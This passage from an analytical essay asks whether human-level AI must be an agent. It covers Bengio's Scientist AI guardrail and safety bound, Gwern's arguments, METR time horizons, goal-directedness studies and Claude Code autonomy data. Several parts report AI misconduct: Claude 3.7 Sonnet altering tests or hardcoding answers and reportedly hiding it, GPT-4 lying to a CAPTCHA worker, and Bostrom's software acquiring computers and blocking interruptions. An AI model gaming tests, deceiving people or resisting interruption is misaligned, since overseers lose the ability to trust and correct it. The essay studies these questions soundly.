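Bengio and colleagues formalise the idea as a symmetry. Suppose a counter moves one step left or right at a time, and any forecast between 25% and 75% becomes the actual probability of the move. If the predictor gives a 70% chance of a step right, for example, the chance becomes 70%. All these forecasts are accurate, so requiring accuracy would not stop a predictor from steering the counter. The symmetry condition requires the forecast of a step right from +3 to equal the forecast of a step left from −3. A predictor that pushed the counter towards +5 from every position would violate this condition, but one that pushed it towards 0 would not, so the protection is incomplete. They apply the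 condition to the training process, since a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors by accident.

Finally, a scaffold decides which answers to release. When an answer could affect its own truth, the scaffold looks for a probability q that would still be right after its release:

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

The "do" means that the predictor treats releasing the forecast as an action with consequences. There may be several solutions. For example, announcing a 5% risk that a bank will fail might keep its customers calm, while announcing 90% might cause a run, and either forecast would be correct once announced. The scaffold chooses between them using explicit rules that people have checked, such as picking the safer one.

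The scaffold also contains a guardrail against a harmful event H that the designers have specified. It uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of H, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If the increase reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer. For example, suppose α = 0.5 and the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 without the answer. If releasing the answer would raise that chance to 3 in 1,000, the log-odds would rise by about 1.1 and the scaffold would withhold it. If the chance would rise only to 1.1 in 1,000, the log-odds would rise by about 0.1 and the scaffold would release the answer.

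### What the safety bound assumes

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if deploying it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of H by more than the designers allow. The proof sorts predictors into bands with similar training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

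probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof just adds up the bands, so the result is useful only if C and R are small.

The case for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Suppose Scientist AI supervises a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 healthy users would take 100 manipulative messages to each. The predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages as safe. If 1% of predictors misjudged any given message, and the errors were independent, the share that misjudged every message would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

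Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. Real errors would probably not be independent, because a network that misjudges one manipulative message is likely to misjudge similar ones for the same reason. They accept in their appendix that dangerous predictors may be much less rare if harmful errors coincide with common ones.

The case for a small C is that training contains no signal pointing towards harmful consequences, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This argument is plausible, but nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Researchers could refute a proposed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small.

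The safety argument also requires that a perfect predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. It might not be, because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together create an unacceptable one. The argument also requires that nobody has chosen the data or the starting probabilities to steer the outcome.

The bound covers only hidden goals in the predictor. It leaves out misuse, hostile prompts, groups of interacting predictors, the safety of agents that people build around a predictor, and errors caused by too little data. It also does not show whether the data contain enough information for the predictor to recognise the relevant dangers.

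The missing evidence about ability matters more to whether human-level AI must be an agent. Bengio and colleagues state what contextualisation must achieve but do not give a finished procedure for it. They argue that a good Scientist AI could in principle predict the next word as a language model does, and so would lose none of a language model's expressive power, but they have not tested this. Scientist AI is therefore a reason to think that human-level ability without goals is possible, but it is not yet an example of it.

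### The cost of waiting for people

Even if a tool could match an agent's judgment, it might be too slow to compete. Gwern makes this argument with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, and a machine does the rest k times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

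1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

As k grows, this factor approaches 1/h. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, then removing all the other delays at most doubles its speed.

The share of time spent on human work also grows as machines improve. Suppose a job takes ten hours, including one hour of human approval. If a machine does the other nine hours' work 100 times faster, the job takes about 65 minutes, and approval takes up 92% of that time. Making the machine even faster would save less than six more minutes, while removing the approval would save an hour. A firm might therefore accept a somewhat worse machine if it could work without human approval.

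People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human errors, even clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Supervisors also lose skill when they rarely have to act, like drivers who follow a navigation system without thinking.

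The argument is strong for trading and missile defence, where a second matters, but much weaker where most of the time goes to something other than human review. In a four-year drug trial, a week of human review takes only about half a percent of the time. People can also reduce the delay by approving a plan or a budget instead of every step, although this leaves more of the decisions to the machine.

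Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain because customers want results more than advice. This supports the prediction that competition will favour agents, but it doesn't show that a human-level tool is impossible. Measuring how far companies have given up human approval would require usage records.

### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

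The second argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is that tools will be worse than agents even at answering questions, because a system can learn more if it chooses what to examine, how long to compute, which data to train on and which experiments to run.

Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce how much is needed. Suppose a material cracks above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a laboratory wants to find that temperature to within one degree. Testing temperatures at random will take on the order of 1,000 tests, but ten are enough if the laboratory always tests the middle of the remaining range. In general, choosing tests this way reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

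Some useful data are very rare until a system acts to produce them. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, because a grip takes a long series of precise movements. A robot that tries its best guess, sees how it fails and tries again can learn to grip. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, first learned to predict the moves in human games, which took it to about professional level, and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

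Recordings of experts also have gaps. A Go program that had learned only from good games could respond badly to a foolish strategy, because no expert had ever tried it. Genewein and colleagues add that watching someone else make decisions can be too little to learn how to make them. For example, hospital records might show that patients on a strong drug die more often, because doctors gave it to the sickest patients for reasons they didn't write down. A system that learned only from the records might conclude that the drug caused the extra deaths.

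However, Gwern counts almost any choice inside a computer as an action, including attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input. By that standard, nearly every modern network has some agency, even if it only predicts. Far fewer systems are agents that plan and act over long periods, and improvements in attention provide little evidence about whether human-level AI must be that kind of agent.

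The laboratory example involves acting in the world to gather information, but Scientist AI could recommend the same ten tests. The robot arm and AlphaGo are better evidence for Gwern, because both had to pursue an outcome to learn. But a game is an unusually favourable case, since a program can easily play millions of times and the winner is always clear.

Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose only to communicate, as a tool does, so its options include all of the tool's. Its best option is therefore at least as good as the tool's, and can be better where other actions help.

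This is correct for ideal systems, but training may not find the best option. Gwern says the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. With limited data, extra options can make a system worse. A new employee who is allowed to change any setting on a machine will often get worse results at first than one who is only allowed to press "start". Gwern concedes that agents can be harder to build and need more computation, and that their extra flexibility requires more data.

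The proof also assumes that the agent pursues what its users want. An agent with a slightly wrong goal could act as a mere tool but might not. A tool with the same flaw would give bad advice, which people could still reject.

Most importantly, the proof compares the best agent with the best tool, so it doesn't show that the best tool would fall short of human level, which is a fixed standard. If the best agent could do the work of a hundred scientists and the best tool the work of ten, the agent would be superior, but the tool would still be well above human level. Gwern acknowledges that the proof even allows the two to be equal.

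### How a tool might become an agent

A tool's own recommendations could also lead to an agent. Suppose a company asks a tool for the cheapest way to reach some goal with the money, staff and equipment it has. The tool is part of that equipment, perhaps the most capable part, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to let the tool pursue it directly. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could recommend a new program that happens to work as an agent, or lead the company to consult the tool so often that its advice decides everything.

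This could happen even if the tool had no wish to be free, because such a plan could score highest. People would still have to carry out the plan and could refuse if they understood it, so the danger is greatest when plans are too complicated to check. Developers could reduce the danger by excluding plans that change the tool from consideration. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking Scientist AI for predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect.

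Bostrom described another way that a tool could come to act as an agent. A programmer might specify only what counts as a solution and leave the software to search for one. For very hard problems, the software would also have to plan the search, including which data and how much computing power to use. Such a plan might involve acquiring more computers and stopping people from interrupting the search. If the software could carry out its plan, it would be acting before it displayed any result. Bostrom concluded that it might be better to build an agent deliberately, so that programmers could see the criteria that guide it.

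In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training itself produces drive. Developers reward success, and success at long, difficult tasks takes persistence and initiative.

Their examples come from models released from 2023 to 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by writing the expected answers into the code or altering the tests, and users reported that it hid some of this. Anthropic's training had apparently rewarded such cheating, though its engineers had not asked for it. To get a worker to solve a CAPTCHA during an evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-4 told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

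These cases show that a model can pursue success in ways its developers didn't intend, but they are weaker evidence that every route to high ability produces drive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating is consistent with training that rewards finished tasks, which Scientist AI would exclude. Bengio and colleagues share much of Yudkowsky and Soares's diagnosis, since they trace hidden goals to training models to imitate people and rewarding them for the effects of their answers. The two groups disagree mainly about whether another kind of training could produce the same ability.

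### Prediction and audited code

Prediction from fixed data has already produced a good deal of general ability. By one estimate, OpenAI used 99.9% of the computation for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to teach it to predict text, and the rest to turn it into a useful chatbot. On this view, tools and agents are more like parts of one system than competitors, in which a large predictor supplies most of the intelligence and a light layer directs it. Companies would still build agents, but would not need agency to make them intelligent.

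The estimate has two weaknesses. It describes a chatbot from 2022, and developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning. It also measures how much of the computation went to reinforcement learning, not how much reinforcement learning added to the system's ability. AlphaGo, for example, trained first on human games, but its later self-play took it past the best human players.

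Learning from text does not rule out agency either. Gwern thought the danger of tools behaving like agents was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents. People write about their plans and desires, and a model that predicts their writing well can continue it in character. Contextualised data are meant to prevent this by presenting a stated desire as evidence about its author.

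In an appendix on capability without goal-directedness, Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that a competitive AI must run experiments, ask questions and use tools. They agree that this work is necessary but say the predictor doesn't have to do it. People can do it, or the scaffold can, following explicit criteria that auditors have checked. The system's goals would then be in code that people can read, instead of in a network's learned weights.

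They set conditions on the use of tools. A search or simulation may be used only to improve the answer to the current question, and its result may enter the predictor only as information. New documents must be contextualised first. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, its developers must define its success as better prediction, not as an effect in the world. Training the predictor on its own interactions and their results would bring back the pressure towards goals, and the safety argument would no longer apply.

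The AlphaGo example is a problem for this reply because AlphaGo became superhuman through the kind of training that these conditions forbid for the predictor. Scientist AI could learn from records of other systems' games, but the hospital example shows that records can leave out what a learner needs. Gwern also argues that learned components tend to outperform handwritten ones, which would count against a scaffold that people have to write and audit. A fair test would compare such a scaffold with an agent trained end to end using the same computing power. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of an agent based on Scientist AI to future work.

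They also note that the whole system may be an agent even if the predictor is not. A scaffold that used the predictor to estimate the likely results of each possible step, took the best step and repeated this for months would be planning and acting towards a goal. If that were the only practical way to reach human level, human-level AI would have to be an agent, but its goals could be written in the scaffold, where people could read and change them.

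## Experiments on acting, tools and human oversight

Researchers can test how much agency adds to a model's ability by keeping the model the same and changing only what it is allowed to do. They can give it a search engine or a programming language, let it try a task several times, or let it choose its own next step. Other experiments add a person to the process and measure whether the results improve.

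### The same model with and without tools

Developers often publish a model's scores with and without tools. The figures below come from announcements by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. AIME is a mathematics competition for high school students, Humanity's Last Exam is a set of specialist questions from many subjects, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software bugs for the model to fix.

| Model | Test | Number of tasks | Score without the addition | Score with it | Addition |
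|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (2025) | AIME 2025 | 30 | 92.7% | 99.5% | Python |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 37.5% | 45.8% | Web search and running code |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 40% | 53% | Web search and running code |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | SWE-bench Verified | 489 | 63.7% | 70.3% | Several attempts, keeping the best |

Python helps a model with mathematics because a program can calculate exactly and check thousands of cases. A search engine supplies facts that the model never learned. Both also give the model more text to work through, so part of the gain comes from extra computation. Neither requires much agency, because a system that looks something up, answers and stops is still close to an oracle. The rules for Scientist AI would allow such a search.

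The gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from extra computation alone. Anthropic had the model attempt each repair several times in parallel, with no attempt drawing on another. It then discarded attempts that broke the software's existing tests and ranked the rest with a scoring model. If a system succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.3, five tries raise that chance from 30% to 83%. An oracle could gain just as much by answering five times, if something could pick out the right answer. Agency helps in a different way when a later attempt uses what an earlier one revealed, such as an error message.

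*Agentless* (Xia and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of letting a model choose its own steps. It used GPT-4o to try to repair 300 software faults through a fixed procedure, in which the model never decided what to do next. The model found the relevant code and wrote several repairs, which the procedure then tested. This method repaired 32% of the faults. SWE-agent, a scaffold in which the same model chose its own commands, repaired 18% and cost more than three times as much.

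However, GPT-4o had little training in acting. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models on long series of commands, so a current model would probably gain far more from the same freedom. The choice of scaffold may also matter less now. In early 2026, METR found that two commercial scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, gave models no clear advantage over its own simpler ones on long software tasks.

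Comparisons like these may be misleading. Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that testing a tool-using model without its tools is like measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. On this view, a model with a code interpreter and a browser is a different cognitive system from the same model alone. This is a fair point when comparing models with people, who also have pen, paper and libraries. But finding out whether human-level ability requires agency still means measuring how much of that ability remains when the model can only answer questions.

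### Time horizons

METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can finish, where length is the time a skilled person needs. It introduced the method in 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system itself might need only minutes.

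*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure for the 228 tasks that METR used until May 2026. Software engineers typically made a total of about four attempts at each task, and a program judged whether they had succeeded. METR averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI system then worked on each task without help, about eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and usually in METR's own scaffold. METR used these runs to estimate how often the system succeeds and did not pick the best one.

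METR then fitted a curve for each system:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success at a task that takes people time t, α reflects the system's ability, and β measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, or 2^(α/β). For example, if β is 0.69, each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success. A system with a 50% horizon of eight hours would succeed at a third of 16-hour tasks and about 80% of two-hour tasks.

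OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. METR's newest estimates are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

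Such figures are very uncertain. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR had few very long tasks, that it had often guessed how long they would take people, and that the best models could finish nearly every task in the set. The November set includes much longer tasks, but their human completion times are also estimates.

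Errors in the human times matter more for a single model's horizon than for the trend. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, could then really be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

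The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

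Almost all of these tasks have a result that a program can check. In November METR added some that depend on judgment, and models did worse on them. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a one-week horizon therefore cannot necessarily replace an employee for a week.

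### Long tasks and "wanting"

In 2023 Soares argued that ability at long tasks goes together with "wanting", in a behaviourist sense that requires no feelings. In this sense, a system wants an outcome if it keeps finding ways towards it despite obstacles. Long projects run into unforeseen obstacles, and a system that can finish them must notice each one and find a way round it. Soares thought that doing this reliably without wanting anything would be close to a contradiction.

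Some of METR's evidence supports this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Adapting to mistakes is a large part of what Soares meant.

But a time horizon measures difficulty, and a task can be hard without having any obstacles to steer around. A model might write, in a single long answer, a mathematical proof that would take a person a month. That would count as a month-long task, even though the model had only written text. METR also ran its models in scaffolds that let them act, so we can't tell from its figures how long a horizon the same models would have had as oracles.

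METR's tasks come with written instructions and end when the model submits its result, so a model can do well by pursuing each goal only until it finishes the task. Soares's critics predicted that AI would manage long tasks without goals that carry over from one situation to another, and that most of its agency would come from scaffolds that prompt it to plan, criticise its plan and carry it out. Testing the prediction about goals would require giving a model a chance to pursue an old goal after its task had changed. METR's time-horizon measurements don't include such a test, so a longer horizon is consistent with both Soares's view and his critics'.

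### Measuring goal-directedness apart from ability

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not fully use the ability it has. Everitt and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, separated these two causes in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They gave models tasks in a simulated world of blocks. The tasks required models to gather information, make a mental effort and carry out plans. They also tested the component skills separately and used the results to predict how well each model would do on the tasks if it fully used its skills.

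Suppose choosing blocks at random gives a tower 50 centimetres high, and a model is skilled enough at measuring and stacking to build one of 90 centimetres. If it builds one of 70 centimetres, it has made half the improvement it was capable of and scores 0.5. A much weaker model that could reach only 60 centimetres, and did, would score 1.

Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its performance, which counts against treating ability and goal-directedness as one quantity. Most models were not fully goal-directed, and prompts urging them to try harder had only a moderate effect. The experimenters set the goals, so the scores measure how hard a model works at an assigned task, not whether it has goals of its own.

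Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goals without knowing them in advance. Since any behaviour maximises some utility function, they asked how much better a goal explains the behaviour than chance does. For a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions,

G(π) = P(π | chosen to earn a random reward) / P(π | chosen at random)

A high value means the policy looks much more like the product of optimisation than an accident. Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to estimate this ratio in small artificial worlds with 10 states and 4 actions. Policies that kept moving and reached many other states tended to score higher than those that stayed in one place.

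The researchers then applied a similar method to Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023. They trained some copies on every token (a word or part of a word) of worked solutions to mathematics problems, and others on only one or ten tokens. A classifier could tell these copies apart by their internal activity, even on a different set of problems. This is weak evidence about goals, because the classifier may have detected only how much feedback the model received in training.

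### How a review graded the evidence

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews the quality of 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control. One of these properties is agency, defined as the ability to act autonomously, make and execute plans, use tools and pursue goals. Three raters judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it and would generalise beyond the laboratory. Each study received a grade of "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient" on each question, and a single "insufficient" was enough to make it "speculative".

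Three of the studies concerned agency, and all pointed towards models having it:

- An experiment by Lynch and colleagues, which put 16 models to work in simulated companies, measured agency reasonably well but earned only "caution" for coverage and realism. Its overall grade was "weakly plausible".
- METR's original study of time horizons earned "caution" on all three questions and was also "weakly plausible".
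- METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use with less robust data, was "speculative" because the raters doubted that it measured agency.

Agency as a whole was therefore "weakly plausible". Uuk and colleagues stress that this rating describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. Their main reservation is that success at programming does not show that a model would act as effectively in very different areas, such as manipulating people.

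The review covers models only up to mid-2025, when time horizons were around two hours. A week-long horizon is a big change, but it wouldn't answer this reservation, which is about the kind of task, not its length. Also, the grade applies to agency in existing models, so even a grade of "highly plausible" would leave open whether a system could reach human level without agency.

### What a person adds

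If people reliably improved a machine's results, there would be less reason to let it act alone. The largest summary of the evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared each human-AI team with the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

On average, the teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the people or the AI working alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, so the AI helped the people more than the people helped the AI. Where people were better than the AI, the team outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

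Two experiments in the analysis show the contrast. In identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. If the person's and the AI's mistakes were independent, a team that always chose the right answer when either had it would have reached about 95% on the birds and 88% on the reviews. The bird experts working with the AI came close to this limit. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one were also poor at telling when the AI was wrong.

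The type of task mattered too. Teams lost 0.27 standard deviations on decisions, such as diagnoses and forecasts, and gained 0.19 on creative tasks, such as producing text and images. The gain was not statistically significant, and only about a tenth of the results involved creative tasks.

Later experiments with language models found similar losses. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave difficult medical cases to 50 doctors. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with the usual reference works. GPT-4 alone scored around 90%, so the doctors who had access to it made little use of its greater accuracy.

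In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public one of ten medical scenarios each and asked what might be wrong. Language models given the full scenario named a relevant condition 95% of the time, but people who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group that could use any sources it liked. Many of those using the models left out symptoms when they described the case, or did not adopt a correct suggestion.

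AI does not always help skilled people either. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI, although they had expected to save time. The tools have since improved greatly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, and it compared people using one model with people using another, so the figure measures the value of a better model, not what the person contributes.

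Most of these experiments measure only accuracy or speed. A human supervisor who makes a system slightly less accurate may still be worth having if they occasionally prevent a disaster, or if somebody has to decide what the system is for. An average over hundreds of ordinary cases would barely reflect either contribution.

### Human-computer teams in chess

Chess has the longest record of human-computer teams, covering the whole period in which machines went from roughly as strong as people to far stronger. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played Veselin Topalov in the first public match of advanced chess, in which each player uses a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. The computers caught both players' tactical errors, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

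In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and computers, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers defeated grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good process could beat a strong player with a worse one. The amateurs were skilled at knowing which program to trust in each kind of position and at directing the programs to look deeper where they disagreed. The bird experts had this same ability, which the readers of hotel reviews lacked.

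The advantage shrank as engines improved. Teams still won more games than unaided engines at a large tournament in 2014, by 53 to 42, but engines have since become much stronger. In correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days over each move, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. People may still find slightly better moves than the engine's, but almost never enough to beat an opponent with the same engine.

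## How much autonomy deployed systems are given

If waiting for people is as great a disadvantage as Gwern argues, we should expect people who could approve every step of a machine's work to increasingly stop doing so. Usage records can test this prediction. The most detailed come from Anthropic, which sells a chatbot, a coding agent called Claude Code, and access to its models for other companies' software through an API. The records cover only Anthropic's customers. To protect privacy, a Claude model reads and classifies the transcripts, so many of the results depend on how accurately it classifies them.

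### Advice and delegation

Anthropic's Economic Index separates "augmentation", in which the user learns, gets feedback or works through a task with the model, from "automation", in which the user hands the task over. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that augmentation made up just over half of conversations with its chatbot, while automation dominated API traffic. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the next report, which covered a week in February, found augmentation in 53% of chatbot conversations, compared with 52% in November 2025.

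Chatbot users were therefore not switching from asking for advice to delegating tasks. But people who want to delegate programming work can use Claude Code instead, so delegation could grow overall without changing the chatbot's figures. PPC Land also reports a sharp fall in automation through the API, but attributes it to a change in how workflows are classified.

Delegation is also different from agency. A shop's software might send every customer email to a model, which labels it as a complaint or an order. This counts as automation because no person is involved in the individual decisions, but the model makes one judgment per email and stops. Even if a high share of use is automated, most of it could be work like this.

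### How long agents run

Claude Code provides better evidence because Anthropic can follow a whole session. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the length of each turn, which starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled within weeks.

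These figures predate the models of late 2026. Turn length is also only a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn and more ambitious users make turns longer.

Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. One of its reasons is that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, far longer than almost any turn. This is weak evidence because a time horizon does not measure how long a model works, and Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable.

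Agents' turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which is better evidence that ability alone doesn't determine how long agents run. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Growing trust would explain both patterns, but so would product improvements.

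### Who decides and who checks

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change, leaving the rest to the agent.

Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, with about eight when users kept control of execution and 16 when Claude made most of the plans. Experts in the task got about 12 actions per instruction, compared with five for novices. The study leaves out sessions that run without a person, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. These sessions presumably involve the most autonomy, so the study probably understates how much people delegate.

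Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they change the settings. According to Anthropic, users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Some of this difference may exist because people who dislike working with an agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Users who approve every action have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run without approving each action, but they still supervised it and stepped in when it went wrong. The most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or supply missing technical information.

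Claude Code also limits its own autonomy. It stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic trains its models to ask for clarification, so how independently an agent works depends partly on its developer.

Through the API, people were involved in 87% of tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. This fits Gwern's argument, because approving every step takes more work when there are more steps. Across nearly a million tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

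These percentages are shares of actions rather than of agents, so a job that takes 100 tool calls counts 100 times as much as a job that takes one. Software engineering, where jobs are often long, accounts for nearly half the sample. Anthropic also cannot see whether a customer's staff review the results later, or whether an apparent action, such as a financial trade, is only a simulation.

People do not always understand how much autonomy they are granting. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misjudged when they needed to take over from an agent. Others hesitated to give the agent instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

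### Capacity to run agents

Li's November 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combines data on chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs AI models to estimate how much agent work the world's computers could do. Growth in raw computing capacity accounts for a factor of 2.6 in the 4.6-fold increase. The remaining factor of about 1.8 reflects chips that can do more agent work for the same raw computing power.

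Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* that the index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as calculation speed. Memory matters because an agent builds up a long record of files, commands and results. To produce each new token, the chips must read the stored form of this record, along with the model's weights. When the record is long, moving the data can take longer than the calculation, in which case faster calculation helps little.

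The 4.6-fold rise is therefore an increase in what the chips could do if people used them to run agents. The same chips can also train new models, answer chatbot questions or sit idle. Even this capacity depends heavily on the kind of work the chips are assumed to do. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that two types of Nvidia chip sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens a second for fairly short requests, but only 500 million for the very long ones that some agents make.

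Epoch AI separately estimates demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The range assumes that all software engineers who use AI daily use it as heavily as Meta's employees do, or as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers to. Traffic at Google and across all providers suggests that demand is growing about tenfold a year. Demand is closer to use, but this range is an extrapolation, and a count of tokens doesn't show how much work people delegated. Epoch AI also estimates that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). This is an upper bound that assumes the agents run on cheap models, not a count of agents in use.

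Epoch AI estimates in *Data Insights* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. These researchers work for a company that makes agents, so their use may not be typical, and the amount they use agents does not show how closely they supervise them.

### Autonomy in stages

Regulators can also decide how much autonomy a system gets. Imagine that a regulator lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, and that supervision loosens in three stages:

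| Patients | What a physician does | What the physician can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | Any mistake the physician notices |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | Further harm from a mistake already made |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Repetition of mistakes that appear in the sample |

For the first 100 patients, the system is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it proposes a treatment and a physician decides. From the 101st patient, the rules let it act on its own decisions. Its autonomy increases without any gain in capability, and the software may be exactly the same.

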